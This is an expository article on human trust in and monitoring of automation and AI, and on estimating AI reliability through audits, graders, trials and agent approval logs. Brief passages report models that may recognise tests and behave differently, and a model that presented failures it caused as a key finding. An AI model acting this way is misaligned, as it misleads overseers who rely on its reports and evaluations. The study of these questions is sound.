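Here *k* is the cost of a check, λ is the number of faults per hour, and *m* is the cost of each hour that a fault goes unnoticed. Checking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when

*t* = √(2*k* ÷ (λ*m*)).

With these numbers, she should check every √(2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 100)) = 1 hour.

| Situation | Best interval between checks |
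|---|---|
| The example above | 1 hour |
| Faults are a quarter as frequent | 2 hours |
| Each check costs four times as much | 2 hours |
| Each unnoticed hour costs four times as much | 30 minutes |

An operator should therefore check a machine half as often if it fails a quarter as often. In the original example, checking every hour is best and loses 1 minute per hour. Checking every half hour or every two hours loses 1.25 minutes per hour, so checking twice as often as necessary wastes as much time as checking half as often as necessary.

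An operator who checks at the best interval will still miss most short failures. If a fault clears after 15 minutes, an hourly check has a one in four chance of finding it. A researcher who counted missed failures would call this operator complacent, although the operator could not have chosen a better schedule.

A researcher can also infer an operator's apparent belief about the machine's fault rate from how often she checks it. If she checks every two hours, she behaves as if it failed once every 400 hours. This implied rate can be compared directly with the machine's actual fault rate. But she would keep the same schedule if she knew the true rate and found each check four times as burdensome as the researcher assumed.

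The best schedule also depends on how researchers model the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives the optimal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task among several. In that model, unlike the example above, the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. People who used constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which counts against complacency as the explanation for the inefficiency.

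The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not remove complacency in people who have several tasks. But someone who checked the automation optimally would also check it less when busy, so the reduced checking may not have been a mistake that practice could correct.

### Comparing checks with what was needed

In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a simpler standard for checking, based on the readings an operator would need to verify an aid's diagnosis completely. Twenty-four people supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers compared the readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis with those needed to verify it. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who accepted it had tended to check less than those who didn't. People who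 had experienced the aid's failures in training checked more than people who had not.

Experiencing one kind of failure may not make people check for another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this kind of training in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Some participants met faults in training that the aid failed to announce, while others only learned that failures might occur. The first group became less complacent about the alarm but did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. A researcher who recorded only one of these two kinds of checking would have misjudged the effect of the training.

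*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tracked trust and checking over a longer session. In the study, 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system while doing two other tasks. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs appeared for ten seconds when a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid was imperfect and told them to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong.

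Among the students who worked for four half-hour blocks, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to decide, so measuring response time alone would not have revealed the difference in checking.

Students' trust ratings fell after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they checked almost everything throughout. An operator's trust rating may therefore return to normal after a failure while she continues to check everything. In this experiment, though, checking had little room to rise, and the instruction to cross-check may have kept it from falling.

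At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. It misled 9 of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure and 2 of the 44 who had. Of these 11 students, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these 4 said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew about the contradictory evidence and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Records of clicks, like logs of people approving an AI agent's actions, can show that someone opened the evidence but not that they took it in.

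Complete verification is also a stricter standard than Moray and Inagaki's. A student who opened 92% of the readings may have been using limited time reasonably. But a nearly complete check can be worthless if the missing reading is the one that distinguishes two faults.

### Checking a language model's answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied how people verify a language model's answers. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer written by GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding whether to accept it. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The others saw it as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

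| | No uncertainty shown | Score for each step | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | 31.8% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% | No significant change |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Final answers right | 65.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Scores for each step greatly reduced checking, but people did not become more confident in the AI or agree with it more often. Shaded words increased agreement without significantly changing checking or confidence. The score for the whole answer had no significant effect on any measure in the table. A researcher's conclusion about trust would therefore depend on the measure they chose.

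Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step scores let people judge the answer without consulting outside sources. That could be dangerous, because the scores came from the model's own statements of uncertainty, and such statements are often overconfident. However, people who saw the scores were about as accurate as people who saw no uncertainty information. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, they were not necessarily complacent, since the checks they skipped may not have been worth making. They also checked wrong answers more than right ones, while people who saw no uncertainty information showed no clear difference.

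### Can trust stand in for reliance?

Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Researchers who treat people's use of automation as a measure of their trust must make the stronger assumption that either can substitute for the other.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both, and found a low correlation between them across people. A similar review in Patton's dissertation lists 25 correlations between rated trust and either use of the automation or agreement with it. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15, although the dissertation's discussion gives the average as 0.13. The highest comes from an experiment with six people.

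At a correlation of 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. If an employer picked the half of operators who trusted a system most, only about 55% of them would be in the half who relied on it most, compared with 50% for a random pick.

Trust and use are more closely related in group averages than in individual operators. When experimenters made automation more reliable, people's trust and use both rose, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as much. If a better aid raised average trust by 20% of the rating scale, use would rise by only about 10% of its range. An employer could therefore halve the rise in trust to forecast the change in use for the group, but not for each operator, because the people whose trust rose most may not be those who changed their behaviour most.

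Ranes and colleagues found no link between stated trust and use of automation among 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators did four simulated flying tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general readiness to trust automation, nor their ratings on the Jian scale after each trial, nor the automation's reliability predicted how much they used it.

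The task and the workload mattered more. The aviators switched on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources, but in only 24 of 68 for monitoring systems. They also followed prompts to switch it on more often when their workload was higher.

This is weak evidence that trust has no effect, because a study of 17 people would probably miss a true correlation of 0.4. Five minutes is also little time to tell whether automation is 70% or 90% reliable. Aviators scored better when they used the automation more, so using it may have been sensible at both reliability levels.

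Trust and reliance can also change together without improving decisions. In 2024 Li and colleagues reported experiments with AI whose stated confidence was too high or too low. Participants struggled to notice this and relied on the AI less appropriately. When participants were told how well calibrated the AI's confidence was, they trusted the miscalibrated AI less, but they also rejected more good advice, so their decisions did not improve.

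### Why the correlation is low

Self-confidence is part of the explanation. Like Lee and Moray, Patton linked people's use of automation to the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. But that difference alone cannot explain a correlation as low as 0.15. If use depended only on the difference, and trust and self-confidence varied equally and independently across people, trust would still correlate with use at 0.71.

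Workload explains differences between situations better than differences between people, because participants in an experiment usually have the same tasks. It could still help explain differences between people if some find those tasks harder than others do. In Patton's third experiment, perceived workload influenced how much people used the automation.

Low stakes may weaken the link between stated trust and behaviour in laboratory studies. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes that trust affects people's dependence on automation only if they face a clear choice and risk something by depending on it. A student who loses nothing by following a bad aid may follow it whether or not she trusts it. If so, the correlation should be higher in dangerous work, but averages from laboratory studies cannot show whether it is.

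Noisy measures also lower a correlation. Suppose researchers took both measures twice, and the first and second results correlated at 0.8 for trust ratings and 0.5 for behaviour scores. A true correlation of 0.24 between trust and behaviour would then appear as 0.15. But for noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.15, the first and second results would have to correlate at only about 0.2 for each measure.

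Trust may also vary too little within a study to show its effect on behaviour, especially if everyone has used the same aid for an hour. If trust varied twice as much in workplaces and its relationship with behaviour were otherwise the same, a correlation of 0.15 would become 0.29. Correcting for both this and the noise in the example gives about 0.45. Trust would then account for about a fifth of the differences in behaviour, so it would be worth measuring but could not replace a record of what people do.

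### Is trust the right target?

If trust predicts behaviour so poorly, making trust match a system's reliability may do little to correct how people use the system. Patton still sees a reason to do so, because operators who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and monitor it so closely that their other work suffers.

Although Lee had co-written the 2004 review that defined calibration, Chiou and Lee argued more broadly in 2023 that designers should support a continuing process of trusting instead of trying to maximise or even calibrate trust. As automation becomes more capable and works alongside people, its ability to respond to them and resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability and reliance.

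Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it does not fit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. She was right to believe the tool about the distance, but that does not settle whether she made a good decision.

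Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which the possible states and consequences are known, from large-world problems, in which some of them are unknown or unknowable. Measuring calibration requires a correct answer, a stable standard and a fixed question. In a large-world problem, there may be no correct answer, and the AI may change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging it. The user may also be asking the wrong question. For example, a hiker caught in fog could turn back or wait for it to clear, but a study that recorded only whether she followed the AI's recommendation would miss those options.

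Defenders of calibration can reply that Lee and See's terms already describe the hiker's mistake. The tool was good at finding the shorter path, but she relied on it to find the safer one. Her trust lacked functional specificity, so a researcher who asked separately about her trust in the tool on distance and on safety could have found the problem.

They can also point out that large problems often contain small ones. There may be no single correct answer to how a patient should spend the last year of life, but a drug dose can still be wrong. If a doctor accepts a wrong dose because she trusts the AI too much, helping her clarify the patient's goals will not correct it. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

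Their alternative is harder to test. They would judge a decision by whether its structure reflected the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate, and they admit that many people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice successful. They also reject Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic benchmark for large-world problems, because it assumes that someone has already settled what the decision is about. Without a benchmark of this kind, however, a researcher can describe how much an operator relied on an AI but has no clear basis for saying that it was too much.

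## Estimating AI reliability when outcomes are scarce or late

Outside the laboratory, testing whether trust matches a system's performance requires estimating that performance. Performance is harder to estimate for the newest AI models than it was for alarms and autopilots. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test are also getting harder to measure.

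### Why the figure is missing

Some work has no agreed right answer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its staff's work, including designing a chart in its house style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. Epoch could score such work only against a rubric listing the qualities it expects from an employee. An employer with different tastes would write a different rubric and get a different score.

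Other outcomes arrive late. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks such as growing cells and producing a virus, some with a language model's help and some without. The paper appeared in February 2026, after newer models had come out. Delay also affects which errors an employer sees first. If an AI tool wrongly refuses a customer's claim, the customer may appeal within weeks, but a fraudulent claim that the tool wrongly approves may take a year to surface, if it ever does. If the supplier replaces the tool's model every four months and an outcome usually takes three months to arrive, only outputs from the model's first month will usually have known outcomes before it is replaced.

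Checking an AI's answer can take a person as long as doing the task. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra did them for an average of $2.33 each. Without an existing solution, an expert checking one of its answers might have to redo the calculation. Software companies have a milder version of this problem. In an Atlassian survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026).

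Serious failures may be too rare to show up in an audit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose one output in 100 contains a £100 mistake and one in 10,000 contains a £1 million mistake. Averaged over all outputs, the large mistakes cost £100 per output and the small ones £1. Yet an audit of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of including no large mistakes.

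Performance also varies by task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index of benchmark results with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A programmer who relied on the overall index would have put more trust in the weaker model for her job.

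Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This does not prove that models act differently when they recognise a test. But if a model were right 95% of the time in tests it recognised and 85% of the time at work, more tests of the same kind would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

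### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch's experiment shows how far a general score can be from performance on a particular job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, interactive data tools and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help. The two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average.

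Their successors are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index but did not do equally well at the work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. An operator who based her trust on the index would trust both models equally and misjudge at least one of them.

The 17-point difference is an estimate. If the difference between two models typically varied by 20 points from one task to another, 11 tasks would be enough to estimate the average difference only to within about 13 points. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. It recommends splitting the variation in scores into components, which can show that an agent that appeared better overall is better only at certain tasks.

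A model that scores 65% on a rubric may also produce acceptable work much less than 65% of the time. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output in the first round if an employee had submitted it, and none of the six models in November met its standard for employees on any task. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 14% of the time. An operator who expects "about 80%" from such a model may be well calibrated about rubric items but greatly overestimate how often it finishes the whole job. An index of paid freelance projects counts only work that human judges consider at least as good as a professional's. The best result that Human Progress reports on it is 16.1%, by the earlier Fable 5.

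The rubric also needs a grader who can see how the model did the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text length limit so low that 22% of the runs it was supervising could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues point out that a person still has to find and fix each such mistake, and someone who read only the conclusions might not have found this one.

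### Errors in the answer key

Even experts' reference answers can contain mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues first graded GPT-6 Astra's physics answers, they marked several correct answers wrong. They consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, the model had solved 49 of the 50 problems, and no other model solved the one it missed.

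A well-known set of mathematics problems also contained errors, on a larger scale. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch's corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same.

Errors in the key do most harm to the scores of the best models. When answers are hard to guess, a model rarely matches a wrong entry by accident, so

measured accuracy ≈ true accuracy × accuracy of the key.

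If 6% of the answer key is wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time scores about 92%, a loss of 6 points, while one that is right 50% of the time scores about 47%, a loss of 3. An operator who correctly expected 98% from the better model would look overconfident.

Re-examining the answers marked wrong removes this bias but may introduce a smaller one in the other direction. If a model and the key make the same mistake, the answer is marked correct and nobody re-examines it. Shared mistakes should be rare when the answer is a long number. However, some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the key and the model were not always independent.

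### The errors nobody looked for

Employers usually have some information about errors because operators find and correct them. But operators check what looks wrong, so the outputs they check are not typical.

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. An operator checks the 200 that look suspicious and finds 60 errors. The other 40 are among the 800 outputs she did not check.

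| Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Errors found ÷ outputs checked | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| Errors found ÷ all outputs | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |
| All errors ÷ all outputs | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |

She can easily compute the first two figures from her log, but both are wrong. They would also rise, to 40% and 8%, if she became better at picking out suspicious outputs and found 80 errors in 200 checks, even though the tool had not changed. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive.

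A researcher who used one of these figures would misjudge the operator as well as the tool. If the operator estimated the error rate at 10%, she would be exactly right, but she would appear to overtrust the tool by 20 points compared with the first figure and to undertrust it by 4 points compared with the second.

A random audit of the unchecked outputs solves this. Someone picks 100 of the 800 at random, checks them fully and finds 5 errors. Each audited output represents eight unchecked ones, so the estimate for all 800 is 5 × 8 = 40 errors. Adding the 60 errors the operator found gives an estimated total of 100, or 10% of all outputs.

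The estimate is uncertain because the audit found only 5 errors. With 5 errors in 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate in the unchecked pile is about 1.6% to 11.3%. That is 13 to 90 errors, so the overall rate is between roughly 7% and 15%. Using the operator's own checks makes this interval narrower. If the employer ignored them and audited 100 of all 1,000 outputs, a typical result of 10 errors would give an interval of about 5% to 18%.

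The calculation assumes that the auditor's choice is random and that a check always finds the error. If the operator and the auditor each recognised only four in five of the errors they looked at, they would find about 48 and 4 respectively, and the estimate would be 8%. An employer can measure how many errors the auditors miss by planting known errors in the work they check. An audit cannot find an error that only a later event will reveal, such as a fraud that has not yet come to light.

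If models can recognise tests, audits of ordinary work have an advantage, because the auditor picks the outputs after the model has produced them. But audits give a poor estimate of how reliability varies between kinds of task. If an audit of 100 outputs covers ten kinds of task equally, it includes only ten outputs of each kind, and finding no errors in ten outputs is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

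### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 100 trials without a failure therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one failed.

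Checking an AI's answers may be much harder than running the trials. At $2.33 each, 30,000 runs on physics problems would cost about $70,000, but if an expert needed a day to check each answer, checking them all would take one person more than a century.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability if some failures go unnoticed. If checkers recognise only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. Repeating a few tasks many times reveals little about how reliable an agent is on other kinds of task. An agent that does 30 tasks a thousand times each has completed 30,000 trials, but it may still fail at every task of a kind missing from the 30.

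Several trials may also fail because of the same error. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, the model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search but only 21 with it. Much of the difference came from a set of linked problems, in which the model with web search made an early sign error and carried it through the rest. Counting those problems as separate failures overstates the evidence that web search made the model worse.

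Average accuracy does not show whether failures are spread evenly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to separate four dimensions of reliability. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing in repeated runs, and robustness is how well it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad its failures are. A more capable model does not automatically do better on these dimensions, so developers need to test them separately.

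Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can deserve different kinds of trust. If one always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, an operator can learn which tasks not to give it. If the other has a 90% chance of success on every task, any task may fail, and the chance of five successes in a row on the same task is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once in each condition, so their scores cannot distinguish these patterns.

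Consistency is the easiest of the four to measure when correct answers are scarce, because it needs no answer key. If a question has one right answer and two runs disagree, at least one run is wrong. If an agent's two runs disagree on 20% of such questions, at least 10% of its answers across both runs are wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, since an agent can repeat the same mistake in every run.

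### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

An employer without an answer key can ask a panel of experts. If three experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook, a majority may be no better than one of them. A panel also has trouble grading a system that is better than its members. If three physicists had shared the errors that Chandra and colleagues found in their answer key, the panel would have rejected correct answers.

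Latent class models can estimate each judge's accuracy when the right answers are unknown. They treat the right answer as a hidden variable and infer accuracy from the pattern of agreement between judges. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979 for doctors who had assessed the same patients. Their method starts with a rough guess at each right answer, such as the majority view, and uses these guesses to estimate each judge's error rates. It then improves the guesses by giving more weight to better judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

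With three judges and yes/no questions, the simplest case can be done by hand. Suppose each judge makes both kinds of error equally often, and the judges make their errors independently. If *g* is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *a* and *b* are their accuracies, then

2*g* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

An AI and two experts, X and Y, judge the same claims. The AI agrees with X on 74% of them and with Y on 66%, and X and Y agree on 62%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the AI,

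2*a* − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24) = 0.8,

so the AI is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for X and 70% for Y. Nobody had to know the right answer to a single claim, although the method does assume that the judges are better than chance. If all three were usually wrong, they could produce the same pattern of agreement.

The method fails when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose a second AI model trained on similar data replaces the person X. It is also right 80% of the time, but it tends to be wrong on the same claims as the first model, so the two agree on 84% of claims instead of 74%. The formula now estimates accuracy at 98% for the first AI, 86% for the second and 67% for Y. It counts the two models' shared mistakes as evidence that they are right, and makes the independent human appear less accurate than she is. An employer who used several language models to grade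 one another could therefore overestimate how much operators should trust them.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges are enough to estimate error rates without known outcomes if there are two groups of cases with different shares of positives. For example, an AI and an expert could both look for fraud at two branches of an insurer, one of which has much more fraud. Each branch supplies three independent counts of how often the judges agree and disagree. That makes six counts for six unknowns, which are each judge's two error rates and each branch's share of fraud. The method assumes that each judge's error rates are the same at both branches. If fraud is harder to detect at the branch with more of it, the estimates will be wrong, and this can't be detected from the data because there are as many unknowns as counts.

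### Model graders and a sample of human grades

A language model can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but it makes errors. For this reason, Chandra and colleagues avoided a model grader by rewriting their problems so that every answer was a number. When that is impossible, an employer can have a model do most of the grading and people correct it. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general method for this called prediction-powered inference.

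Suppose a grader marks 10,000 outputs and judges 6% of them wrong. People then grade a random 200 of the same outputs and find 20 wrong. On those 200, the grader had marked 12 wrong, of which 11 really were. It missed 9 errors and raised 1 false alarm, so its error rate was 4 points too low. The corrected estimate is

6% + (10% − 6%) = 10%.

Here the estimate is 10% with or without the grader, but the grader makes it more precise. The 95% interval is about 7% to 13% with the grader, compared with 6% to 14% for the human grades alone. Without the grader, people would have had to grade about 360 outputs instead of 200 to get the narrower interval.

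The gain depends on how closely the model's grades match people's judgement. Random grades would not narrow the interval at all. Even a poor grader does not bias the corrected estimate, so the method is safer than using a model's grades uncorrected. Uncorrected grades can be biased in ways that are hard to predict. In Epoch's November round, models preferred their own output to better human work.

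The human grades have to be accurate and come from a random sample. If people grade only the outputs that the model flagged as doubtful, the problem of selective checking returns. The correction also goes out of date. The grader may miss a larger share of the mistakes in a new version of the AI, and probably will if the developer trained that version to score well with the same grader. The employer then needs another 200 human grades.

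### Trials that measure the outcome

A randomised trial can show whether an AI helps without anyone having to judge its individual outputs. The researcher gives the AI to some people but not others and compares their results. In the biology trial, access to a language model made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks.

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial to compare how software developers thought AI affected their speed with its measured effect. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

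This is a calibration test with belief and performance in the same units. The developers overestimated the benefit by 39 percentage points. They could have seen how long each task took them, but not how long it would have taken without AI, so finishing a task gave them little evidence of whether AI had helped.

That gap applies to the tools of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem that METR had when it repeated the trial with newer tools from August 2025: many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

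| Participants | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the late figures probably understate the benefit, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The bias could be large. If AI saves 50% of the time on four tasks in ten and 10% on the others, and all tasks take equally long, the average saving is 26%. If developers submitted only the other six, the measured saving would be 10%. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged participation. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which makes their recorded times less reliable.

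The data that METR did collect provide some support for this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so their expectations partly predicted where AI helped. But this reanalysis cannot estimate the effect on tasks that nobody submitted.

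METR has since tried substitutes that need fewer resources. In one, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Nobody did the same tasks without AI for comparison, which is a bigger problem than the wide range. Epoch AI adapted the method to estimate the work behind a software project, and acknowledges that it has no ground truth for checking how it divides up contributors' working hours.

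Another approach is to ask people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI and how much faster they worked. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, someone may use AI to build an interactive display of her data that she would never have made by hand. She saves a lot of time compared with building it by hand, but the display may be of little value to her. The survey is still open to the error that the first trial exposed, because it relies on people's own estimates of what would have happened without AI.

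In the newest study design, all participants use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids making people work without AI and prevents them from holding back a favourite task. However, the pilot covers a single task and compares the two models only with each other, so operators cannot use it to estimate how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

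## Approval logs and planted errors in deployed AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents request their operator's approval before they act, and the software logs the answer. Companies that sell agents therefore have records of decisions that people made in their ordinary work, which laboratory studies of trust lack. The logs don't show whether operators were right to approve an action.

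### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%.

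Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it stops or the user interrupts it. The two measures conflict as signs of trust.

| Reading | Why auto-approval rises | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Users have learned where the agent is reliable | Auto-approval rises most on tasks where the agent makes few serious errors |
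| Fatigue | Users are tired of answering prompts | Users answer faster and catch less as prompts pile up, and recover after a break |
| A shift to monitoring | Users watch the work instead of approving each step | Interruptions come soon after harmful actions begin, and stop them |

Anthropic favours the third reading, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It also mentions two other possible causes: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

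Some evidence supports each reading. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with justified trust, although a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

The evidence for the other two readings comes from users' own reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, which is consistent with monitoring.

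Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had received enough help to continue alone.

The comparison also depends on the unit. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as new users' turns, 9% of turns is equivalent to 4.5% for the same amount of work, slightly below the new users' rate. The comparison also mixes changes in users over time with differences between users, since someone who stays for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Following the same users over time would separate the two.

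### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. It points out that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command. A careful user would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were safe.

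Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its operator approves 970.

| How she chose the 30 refusals | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| She recognised every harmful request | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| She refused at random | 0.3 on average | 9.7 on average | 29.7 on average |
| She misjudged every harmful request | 0 | 10 | 30 |

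The approval rate is 97% in every row. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so a higher approval rate could mean that the operator's judgement had improved. Like compliance with alarms, approval can't show whether trust is calibrated until someone establishes which requests were harmful. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) makes the same point about legal AI, where a high acceptance rate "may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer".

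The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the operator. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. If such a rule removed 800 harmless requests that the operator in the example would have approved, she would approve 170 of the remaining 200. Her approval rate would fall from 97% to 85%, even though her judgement had not changed.

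Averages can also hide selective attention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do, they may mostly refuse dangerous requests, but we can't tell this from the overall approval rate.

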